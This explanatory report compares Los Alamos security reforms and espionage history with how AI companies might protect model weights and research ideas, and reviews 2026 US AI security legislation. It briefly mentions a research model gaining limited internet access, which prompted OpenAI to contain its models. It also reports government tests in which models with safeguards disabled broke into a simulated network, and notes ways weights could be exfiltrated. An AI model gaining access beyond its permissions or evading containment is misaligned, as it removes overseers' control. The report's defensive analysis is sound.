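Better physical and computer security cannot stop a scientist from leaving a laboratory and taking a job in China. *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the private intelligence company Strider, identified 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. According to Strider, some of them later worked on hypersonic weapons, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

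A letter to DOE and the White House science office, published by the Office of Rep. Waltz (2022), summarised the company's figures. Of the 162 scientists, 113 had been postdoctoral researchers or permanent staff, and Chinese government talent recruitment programmes had selected at least 90 of those 113. Members of Congress saw this as a threat to national security, and some people might conclude that China has gained more from recruitment than from espionage.

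Strider's evidence does not establish that the scientists took secrets to China. Public sources, which Strider used, can show that someone worked at Los Alamos and later on a Chinese weapons programme, but they are much less useful for showing what the person learned at the laboratory rather than at a university or in China. Most of the research at the weapons laboratories is unclassified, so a returning scientist may have taken home valuable expertise without knowing any secrets. Strider says in its summary of the report that some of the scientists had held high-level security clearances, but does not give a number.

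The total averages fewer than five returning scientists a year. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos over those 35 years and how many of them stayed in the United States. Strider has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes the report alongside advice on how organisations can protect themselves. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of its figures, though it does not make them wrong.

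The value of the stolen secrets is just as uncertain, as US intelligence agencies acknowledged in 1999. Without a reliable estimate for either route, no one can reliably say which helped China more. Strider makes a narrower and more convincing point that a country can benefit from a weapons laboratory by hiring its former staff, and that much of this hiring is legal. The 2025 ban on most Chinese visitors may reduce future recruitment, but it cannot affect scientists who have already left.

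### Which risks fell, and which moved?

The risk of theft on portable storage has fallen most clearly. On 25 September 2008, five days before DOE's deadline, Anastasio told Congress that 94% of the classified workstations Los Alamos planned to convert were now diskless. The laboratory had also put controls on every port of its classified computers and locked its server cabinets. Copying files as Lee did, or as the contract worker did in 2006, would now be much harder.

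Phones have brought back part of that risk, because a thief can use one to film the screen of a diskless terminal. DOE has recently warned the contractors at Los Alamos and Livermore about unauthorised devices in secure areas.

The risk of someone stealing nuclear material from Los Alamos has probably fallen too. By March 2008 the laboratory had moved its most sensitive nuclear material from nine areas into one, which gave guards fewer places to protect. But Y-12 had also concentrated its uranium in a heavily protected building, and guards there still failed to stop three protesters from reaching its wall.

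Other risks moved to the computer networks. A dishonest administrator could do the most damage on the classified network, while an attack on an unclassified system can come from anywhere in the world. Anastasio said in 2008 that outsiders were trying to break into the laboratory's internet-connected systems thousands of times a day.

No one knows how much espionage has gone undetected. Peter Lee pleaded guilty about 12 years after he disclosed laser secrets. If another case took as long, a scientist who gave away secrets in 2015 might not face a court until 2027.

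## Which of these controls could AI companies copy?

AI companies could most easily copy the controls that make large files hard to remove. Storing models only on central servers, limiting outbound data and reducing the number of people with access would slow research relatively little, and some developers report taking such steps. Isolated networks, security clearances and strict compartments would slow it much more. Research ideas would still be hard to protect, because scientists can share them in conversation.

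### Weights and ideas

A frontier AI developer has two main kinds of secret. One is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which can take up terabytes. The other is its research ideas, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation RAND, notes that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a phone call.

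At the weapons laboratories, the nearest equivalents are weapons codes and knowledge of warhead design:

| | Weapons codes | Model weights | Warhead design knowledge | AI research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Computer files | A very large computer file | Documents, test data, memory | Code, documents, messages, memory |
| Who has to use it | A few thousand cleared staff | Customers, over the internet | Designers and engineers with clearances | Researchers, mostly without clearances |
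| What else a thief needs | Nuclear material, factories, weapons engineers | AI chips | Nuclear material, factories, weapons engineers | AI chips, data, skilled researchers |
| How long it stays valuable | Decades | Until better models are easy to get | Decades | Weeks to years |

Stolen model weights are useful much sooner than stolen weapons codes. China would have needed years of engineering to build a warhead using a stolen code, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model immediately.

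Weights are also harder to lock away than weapons codes, because a company earns money by letting customers use them, while the labs never had to offer their codes to the public. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier work on weights, said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A rival can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, which OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using.

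The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Los Alamos removed disks from its classified computers partly so that a thief could copy data no faster than a video camera could film the screen. At 5,000 characters per screen and one screen per second, filming a two-terabyte model would take more than 12 years. This control would do less to protect research ideas, many of which would fit on one screen.

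Those ideas may be worth more than any single model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief who learns such a technique can use it in every later model if they have the chips, data and staff to apply it.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to research ideas in July 2026. The controls in this table come from their version, except for the rule about servers, which is from the 2024 report:

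| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No external removable media; formal compartments; screening of new staff |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Networks with no outside connection; two-person access; strict travel rules |
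| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearances; no remote work; separate supply chains |

Diskless computing, the laboratories' most successful reform, belongs around the middle of this scale because it defended against insiders without a state's hacking resources, such as Wen Ho Lee and the contract worker of 2006. A company that copied it would still need much more protection against Chinese intelligence, which belongs at level 4 or 5.

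RAND defines even level 5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the worst attacks. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the 2024 report, the necessary measures could take five years. They include completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts weights for use but never releases the decrypted copy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of 43 controls, aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to arrange.

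### Holding on to the weights

Los Alamos moved classified files from office computers to servers in controlled rooms. The AI equivalent is to let researchers run and modify a model on a company's servers but not download it. This should barely slow research, because the largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, but expected the practice to decline.

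Once the weights are on servers, a company can limit how fast data leaves. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy, which would give security staff time to notice, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only a hundredth of a second. The laboratories had no close equivalent, since a thief with a tape or a USB drive did not need the network.

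In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had introduced early limits of this kind. It said its new security standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as state programmes that specifically target the company.

Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. A service that sends a billion two-kilobyte answers a day transmits two terabytes of legitimate data, as much as the whole model in the previous example, and a thief might hide stolen weights in that traffic. Companies would therefore have to check what leaves these servers as well as how much. Tight limits would probably be easier to impose on research computers.

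Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights is probably the cheapest control. For decades, the laboratories gave clearances to thousands of people who did not need them. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

Those groups would include system administrators, whom the Los Alamos computing staff feared most. One defence is a two-person rule, like the one Los Alamos planned for its server racks. The National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after the Snowden leaks, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights. Waiting for approval matters little for rare tasks but would be maddening for experiments that researchers run dozens of times a day.

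An inventory of model weights is also more practical than an inventory of disks. A company has far fewer copies of its best model than Los Alamos had disks, and software can record each one. A thief's copy would still be missing from the record, as Lee's tapes were, so the record is useful mainly for finding forgotten copies and, after a theft, for working out who had access.

Better hardware could eventually protect weights even from administrators. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked security priorities. Hardware that protects weights and other secrets while a model is running came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Neither was among the top few for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that the specialists expected them to be expensive.

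### Cutting networks off

AI developers have begun to isolate some of their work from the internet, as the laboratories do with weapons data. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access. It made that change after a research model gained limited internet access, so the change was meant to contain its own models as well as to keep thieves out.

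Isolating a network is harder at an AI company than at Los Alamos because engineers routinely download open-source software, which someone would have to inspect and carry into the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put networks without outside connections at level 4, along with a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. An AI company could run its own assistant inside the isolated network, but would then have to control what the assistant revealed. The RAND study warned that an assistant with access to all of a company's code might show one team's secrets to another.

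Isolating a network is not enough to secure it. GAO found in 2009 that the classified network at Los Alamos was still vulnerable to insiders. A company that isolated its network and then relaxed its other controls could be vulnerable in the same way.

### Vetting staff and visitors

The laboratories require a clearance before anyone handles weapons secrets. AI companies can check references, criminal records and past employers, but they lack the government's investigators and intelligence files. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that fear of breaking discrimination rules kept companies from checking applicants thoroughly. They wanted the government to change those rules and share what it knew about security risks.

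Slow vetting would be a serious problem for AI companies. Laboratory clearances took roughly a year in 1991. If company vetting took as long and AI techniques kept improving at the historical rate RAND reports, the computing power needed for a given result would fall by almost two-thirds while a new researcher waited to start. Companies could shorten the wait by letting people begin on less sensitive work, as long as that work was not a pretext for giving them full access later. They have little reason to copy the laboratories' polygraph screening, which wrongly flags too many honest people.

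A nationality ban would hurt AI companies more than it hurts the laboratories. The laboratories' 2025 ban applies to visitors, whereas a ban at an AI company would often affect employees. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that Chinese nationals made up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. AI Frontiers cited an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, though many have since become citizens or residents of other countries.

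Ordinary visitor rules would be much cheaper. Companies could escort guests, keep them out of research areas and ask staff to report unusual approaches. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested closing the blinds during internal presentations. But these rules apply only at the office, and the security experts RAND consulted worried most about what employees say elsewhere, at conferences and parties. Peter Lee's case showed that the laboratories never solved that problem either.

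### Compartments for ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered compartments the most important control for AI ideas. Compartments formalise the kind of need-to-know rule the laboratories used. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, the company keeps formal lists of who may know what, labels documents and monitors what passes between groups. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments.

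Some AI companies use milder forms of compartmentation. The Financial Times reported that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies could restrict access much further. He wrote that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at each company needed the key details of any one breakthrough. He pointed out that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

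Compartments probably slow research more than any other control here. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, cites a study of how important new materials were discovered. When scientists with complementary knowledge were several contacts apart in the network of human contacts, discovery slowed by more than 50% on average. AI research differs from materials science, and a company can appoint a few people to look across its projects. But a rule that confined each employee to one compartment would deliberately create this kind of separation.

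Companies also cannot make a full inventory of ideas. They can label a document describing a training method, but the same method may exist in code, chat messages and its developers' memories. They would do better to list and protect the few ideas that a competitor could not easily rediscover. John Hamre's commission wanted DOE to guard its secrets in much the same way.

### The argument over nuclear-grade secrecy

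Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to protect themselves at least as strictly as the weapons laboratories do, with isolated and guarded data centres, security clearances, researchers working in sealed facilities, and regular test attacks by government hackers. He thought this would be possible only with government help. One security expert he cited estimated that even a private crash programme would probably fail to stop China if stealing a model's weights were its top priority.

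Aschenbrenner argued that companies were judging the delay from security controls by its effect on their own competitive position, when they should have considered the country's. A company that slows its research by 10% may lose to a competitor, so it has a reason to avoid the controls. If every American company accepted the same delay, none would fall behind the others, and the country would keep a lead that theft could otherwise destroy. This argument about competition is sound, but Aschenbrenner compared progress at 90% speed with the immediate theft of everything, and the real choice is likely to be less extreme. A thief may still obtain some secrets under strict controls, and may not obtain all of them under weak ones.

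Security against a superpower is "implausible", according to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned that closing every route for spies could take years, drive foreign researchers abroad and force those who remained to move to an isolated site. Rival states might also see such a project as a bid for dominance and sabotage it. They preferred security good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, because they thought the public release of a dangerous model would do more harm than its theft by a superpower.

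Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, raised a similar objection to a remote, Los Alamos-style town. He told AI Frontiers that leading engineers would join a start-up if the alternative was "rural North Dakota".

Nevo's point about small groups answers much of this objection for weights, because a company can forbid a foreign researcher to copy a model without dismissing them. Such restrictions work much less well for ideas, because people cannot do research without knowing what they are working on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected a sharper conflict between security and productivity for ideas than for weights. Their 20 experts generally accepted that strong protection was expensive and that the threat was serious, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. Those from intelligence backgrounds favored soundproof rooms and shielded buildings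 more than those from ordinary computer security did.

The best case for copying the laboratories therefore extends only to strict protection for model weights and compartments for a few exceptional ideas. If American companies tried to keep every research idea from China, they could lose many of the people who produce those ideas.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already moved the weights of one frontier model into a weapons laboratory. It agreed to work with Microsoft to put a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that van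 der Weij quoted on the forum LessWrong.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network by the end of August 2025. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia could use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The model was still useful behind an air gap. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

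However, moving Venado to the secure network cut off other scientific projects, which was one reason Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. The model also became outdated quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, and staff could not simply download it onto a classified machine. That November, Generous and colleagues complained that the defence establishment had little ability to use the most powerful models, mainly because it lacked computing equipment and flexible purchasing rules.

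Venado is a weak test of whether isolation can protect model weights. OpenAI kept other copies of o3 on the servers that answered its customers, so a thief did not need to break into Los Alamos to steal the weights. The secure network mainly kept the laboratory's nuclear data from leaking through its use of the model. The test is also limited by scale, because Venado has 2,560 main AI chips, enough to serve researchers at three laboratories, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues say that training a leading model takes tens of thousands.

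Such partnerships may even give spies new openings. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that a spy who found the laboratories too well defended could attack a company or cloud service that shared data with them. It also argued that adversaries might hesitate to steal from a company with such close ties to the nuclear programme, for fear of a stronger American response. That is possible, but Chinese intelligence was willing to spy on the nuclear programme itself.

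### Is there time for an eight-year conversion?

AI companies probably have much less time than the eight years DOE took to reach its deadline for diskless computing, because their own products are making attacks easier to carry out.

In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In April, the institute had only just seen a model defeat its small, weakly defended test network.

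The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that amateurs and ordinary criminals lack the skills of state hackers. That assumption looks much weaker when a successful attack costs less than a cheap laptop. A company that planned for level 3 attackers may soon find that many of them can do what only level 4 attackers could do in 2024.

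Companies can move faster than DOE did. Much of DOE's delay came from waiting for an Energy Secretary to adopt the plan, which an AI company's chief executive could do within a day. Companies also install new data centres constantly, so they can build protections into new equipment instead of converting old offices one by one. Guarded facilities, trusted supply chains and hardware that is still being developed will take longer, which is why RAND advised companies that might need the higher security levels to start preparing before they were sure they would need them.

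The quickest protection may resemble what the Defense Department did after WikiLeaks, which was to turn off a dangerous function on computers it already had. While the slower work continues, AI companies could withdraw unnecessary access to weights, delete stray copies and cap outbound data. A cap would work as well against an AI hacker as against a human one, provided the attacker could not switch it off. Administrators at Los Alamos could switch off the block on USB storage, so an AI company would be wise to enforce its cap with separate equipment that no single administrator can change.

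## Who could require AI companies to adopt such controls?

At the start of December 2026, no federal law set a minimum standard for protecting a private company's model weights against theft. The government could ask companies for promises, write security terms into its purchase contracts and restrict some exports. Only Congress could impose anything like the weapons laboratories' controls on every leading developer, and the main bills before it dealt more with what models might do than with theft.

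### What ownership gave DOE

DOE could order Los Alamos to replace its computers because the department owned them, paid for their replacements and controlled the information they held. It decided who received a Q clearance, and anyone who passed on Restricted Data risked prison. When two disks seemed to be missing in July 2004, the Energy Secretary stopped work with such disks across the department within 19 days.

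AI companies own their models, hire from all over the world and answer to investors who expect them to sell to the public. The government can prosecute people who steal from them, but only after the secret is lost. Ordinary classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot simply classify a company's model. But the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it, so Congress has a precedent for imposing secrecy on private ideas.

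DOE owned its laboratories but often failed to make them comply, and they ignored its rules on firewalls for years. A regulator of AI companies would have less power than DOE had, but it might meet less resistance on security, because an AI company may have to compete against its own stolen model, while a contractor operating a laboratory lost no customers when it lost a weapons code.

### The law in December 2026

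President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave national security agencies 30 days to examine the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities. Companies could decline, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished a framework for the tests in August but kept it from the public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result de facto licensing and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company that wants the White House's goodwill may treat the voluntary review as compulsory, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework addresses theft.

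The White House also has an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to some. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a compliance review by an independent board committee. These commitments are voluntary, and because they concern safety in general, a company could probably meet all of them without making its weights harder to steal.

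California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published plan. But each company writes its own plan, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

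### Seven substitutes for ownership

The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Route | What it could compel | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing, since a company can withdraw | Weeks or months |
| Procurement terms | Any control, but only at companies that want federal business | Months to years, as agencies sign new contracts |
| Licensing | Security checks before a company trains or releases a model | Years, since it needs a law and then detailed rules |
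| Liability | Payment after harm | Years, and only after a lawsuit |
| Export control | Government permission before weights go to foreigners | Weeks, under existing powers |
| Classification | Clearances, secure buildings and criminal penalties | Years, since private models would need a new law |
| Government-run project | Everything DOE can require of a weapons laboratory | Years |

The laboratories' history is a reason to be wary of voluntary promises, even those with deadlines. The contractor at Los Alamos earned money for security by completing paperwork on time, whether or not secrets were safer. The White House accord sets a deadline for companies to hire an auditor but none for the auditor to finish. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on the executive order, objected to relying entirely on "institutional faith" where "verifiable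 evidence" was needed.

Procurement terms would be harder to evade, because an agency can refuse to pay. PDD-61 introduced this approach at the laboratories, but two years later DOE had still not set the standards for rewards and penalties. AI procurement has a similar problem. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a procurement gate, a check that developers must pass before they can sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replied that the gate relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. The problem is smaller for theft than for dangerous behaviour, because agencies can start from the controls listed in RAND's security levels.

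A licence would have to cover a model's training and storage as well as its release, because spies can steal the weights as soon as training ends. DOE's 2004 stand-down is a useful precedent because each site had to pass an independent check before it could resume work with classified disks.

Liability is a poor way to make AI companies guard against theft. A House Democrat released draft legislation in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But if a foreign state steals from an AI company, there may be no identifiable victim who could sue, and the company may never learn of the theft. Penalties at Los Alamos were also weighted towards visible harm. The largest followed a nuclear waste accident rather than a loss of secrets.

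Export controls may be the quickest way to compel AI companies to adopt such measures. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This account comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation. Export rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, so they could force companies to restrict who handles model weights. However, licensing would not itself stop theft, and the laboratories' record with foreign visitors shows how easily such checks can lapse.

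### RAND's study of other industries

Other industries offer better precedents than the weapons laboratories for regulating privately held secrets. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined how the United States enforces security rules on organisations outside government. They reviewed published research and held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They say they studied seven regimes but list eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power stations, contractors with classified information, defence contractors' networks, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards.

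The nuclear case concerns power stations rather than weapons laboratories. That makes it more relevant to AI in one way, because private companies own many of the stations and the government has to regulate them from outside.

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a working regime needs four things:

- a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it;
- clear security requirements;
- a way to verify compliance, such as audits;
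- penalties, or benefits that the body can take away.

Regimes that were weak in any of these had more gaps in security. DOE in the 1990s illustrates this, though it was not one of the cases. It had many requirements but followed up on them poorly, and for most of the decade it could not fine contractors for mishandling classified information. The study also recommended matching the rules to the risk and consulting the companies that must follow them. John Hamre's commission had given DOE similar advice.

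It then compared four models for AI:

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Security approval for companies selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

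Under the first model, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Its staff would inspect companies and try to break into their systems, and it could impose fines or suspend operations. RAND expected only this model to defend against hostile states. Under the fourth model, the government would share intelligence and let companies use its own test attackers and vetting programmes.

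The ratings are judgements, and the "high" for compliance under the first model may be optimistic. DOE had more power over its laboratories than this institute would have over companies, yet the laboratories complied poorly for decades. Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one model. They thought the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers believed AI to be and on whether market pressure was enough.

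### What the bills say about theft

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address theft directly by requiring large developers to publish a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days, and companies would have at least a year to publish theirs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that unauthorised access to weights would count as a "critical safety incident" even if it caused no harm.

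The bill has two gaps. A spy who stole only a new training method would not trigger an incident, because research ideas are not weights. The plans also focus on catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A theft that only helped China catch up would not meet that definition. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

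They considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In November its sponsors also promised civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither account mentions protection against theft. The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing.

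Evaluators inside a company might notice careless handling of model weights, but the laboratories' history suggests that their presence alone would not ensure good security. The NNSA had federal staff at every site, yet its Livermore office gave security there a perfect rating shortly before inspectors found it badly lacking, and officials at Y-12 believed they had no power to get broken equipment repaired. Congress would therefore need to give evaluators an explicit duty to check security and the authority to order repairs, and to send separate inspectors to check their work. The evaluators would also need vetting, since each would be another insider.

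*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system, with resident examiners like the Pentagon staff who work inside defence contractors' factories. Agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as DOE does with nuclear facilities, and each level would have its own safeguards. DOE's recent warning to the contractor at Los Alamos shows that such levels also need checking.

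Other proposals mention theft more briefly. Legislative text that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July includes "model theft or extraction attacks" in its definition of AI security vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a House bill would have GAO audit the protection of model weights. Such an audit could be valuable, because GAO found weaknesses at Los Alamos that the laboratory had missed, but GAO can only recommend changes.

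None of these proposals had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but had not reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An earlier bill to require cybersecurity standards, AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), expired when the last Congress ended. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Rules can also be delayed, as DOE's security fines were.

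### Would a Commerce regulator repeat DOE's divisions?

All three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Commerce does not run AI laboratories, so it would avoid part of DOE's problem. DOE's security officials had to argue with colleagues when security rules slowed their weapons work, and the NNSA fought DOE headquarters for years over who could give orders.

But Commerce has its own conflict of interest, since it promotes American exports and also restricts some of them. A regulator who wanted to hold back a product might have to persuade a Secretary who was helping to sell it. Under the July FRONTIER text, that Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. Even the NNSA's Administrator, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, has often struggled to act independently.

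The greater danger is conflict between departments. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House task force behind the accord, the National Security Agency has its own AI security centre, and the FBI investigates spies. A 2025 Senate bill would have DOE start evaluating advanced AI within 90 days of becoming law, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also requires a plan for standards, certification and licensing. States could add their own rules. A draft bill in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. A company could therefore end up answering to many overseers, as Sandia did when it answered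 to nine DOE security organisations.

Counterintelligence would be especially awkward because the Commerce Department would need the FBI and the intelligence agencies to tell it which companies foreign spies were targeting. DOE and the NNSA struggled to agree on rules for sharing that kind of information, even though the NNSA is part of DOE.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A single authority would prevent conflicting orders, but it would be of little use if it could rarely act. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Congress could instead name one office to set security standards and specify who settles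 disputes with other agencies, which DOE refused to do for the NNSA.

### The argument over military-grade protection

Some people think ordinary regulation would be too weak, whoever ran it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (War on the Rocks), the political scientist Arnold (2025) argued that AI companies still behave like ordinary technology firms, although foreign intelligence services treat them as strategic sites. He cited a finding by the consultancy Gladstone AI that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed making companies disclose their safety tests and plans, but Arnold replied that disclosure cannot stop spying.

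He wanted stricter rules for more dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. The law would require developers of intermediate-risk models to keep their weights and new algorithms secret. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff for security clearances, and classify both the models and the methods used to build them. He also supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, under which the National Security Agency would write a non-binding security playbook for AI.

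Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because Arnold proposes that the government share it, as DOE pays for security at the laboratories. But public funding is not always reliable. Los Alamos cut its core computer security spending while it was moving secrets onto its network. RAND warned that strict rules could also shut out small companies and give Chinese rivals an advantage. Congress could exempt most small companies with a threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. That would not remove the risk from foreign rivals.

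Secrecy is a more serious problem. Arnold, who has written a book about the harm of excessive government secrecy, still thought the risk justified secrecy here. But a company could not sell a classified model to the public, and independent researchers could not test it for dangers. Secrecy can also hide mistakes because outsiders cannot check classified evidence, as the dispute over the Cox Committee's findings showed.

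Companies would also lose talented researchers if they had to require clearances. Government background checks can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, and investigators might be unable to complete them for many leading researchers from China. Clearing only the few people who can copy weights would limit these losses, but Arnold also wanted to classify research methods, which would mean nearly every researcher on an advanced model needed a clearance.

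A government-run project would have the same difficulties on a larger scale. It would need guarded buildings, isolated servers and a way to check every component for sabotage. The wartime Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and it had no private competitors trying to hire its physicists for their own bomb projects. A modern version would have to compete for staff with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

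A government AI project could keep its models offline, which a company with customers can hardly do. Otherwise, government ownership is a weak argument for such a project, since Los Alamos was government property when Wen Ho Lee copied classified files onto tapes. It would be better for companies to keep their laboratories and accept strict government rules for the weights of their most dangerous models. The help with vetting and test attacks that RAND described could start sooner, because it does not depend on a new regulator.
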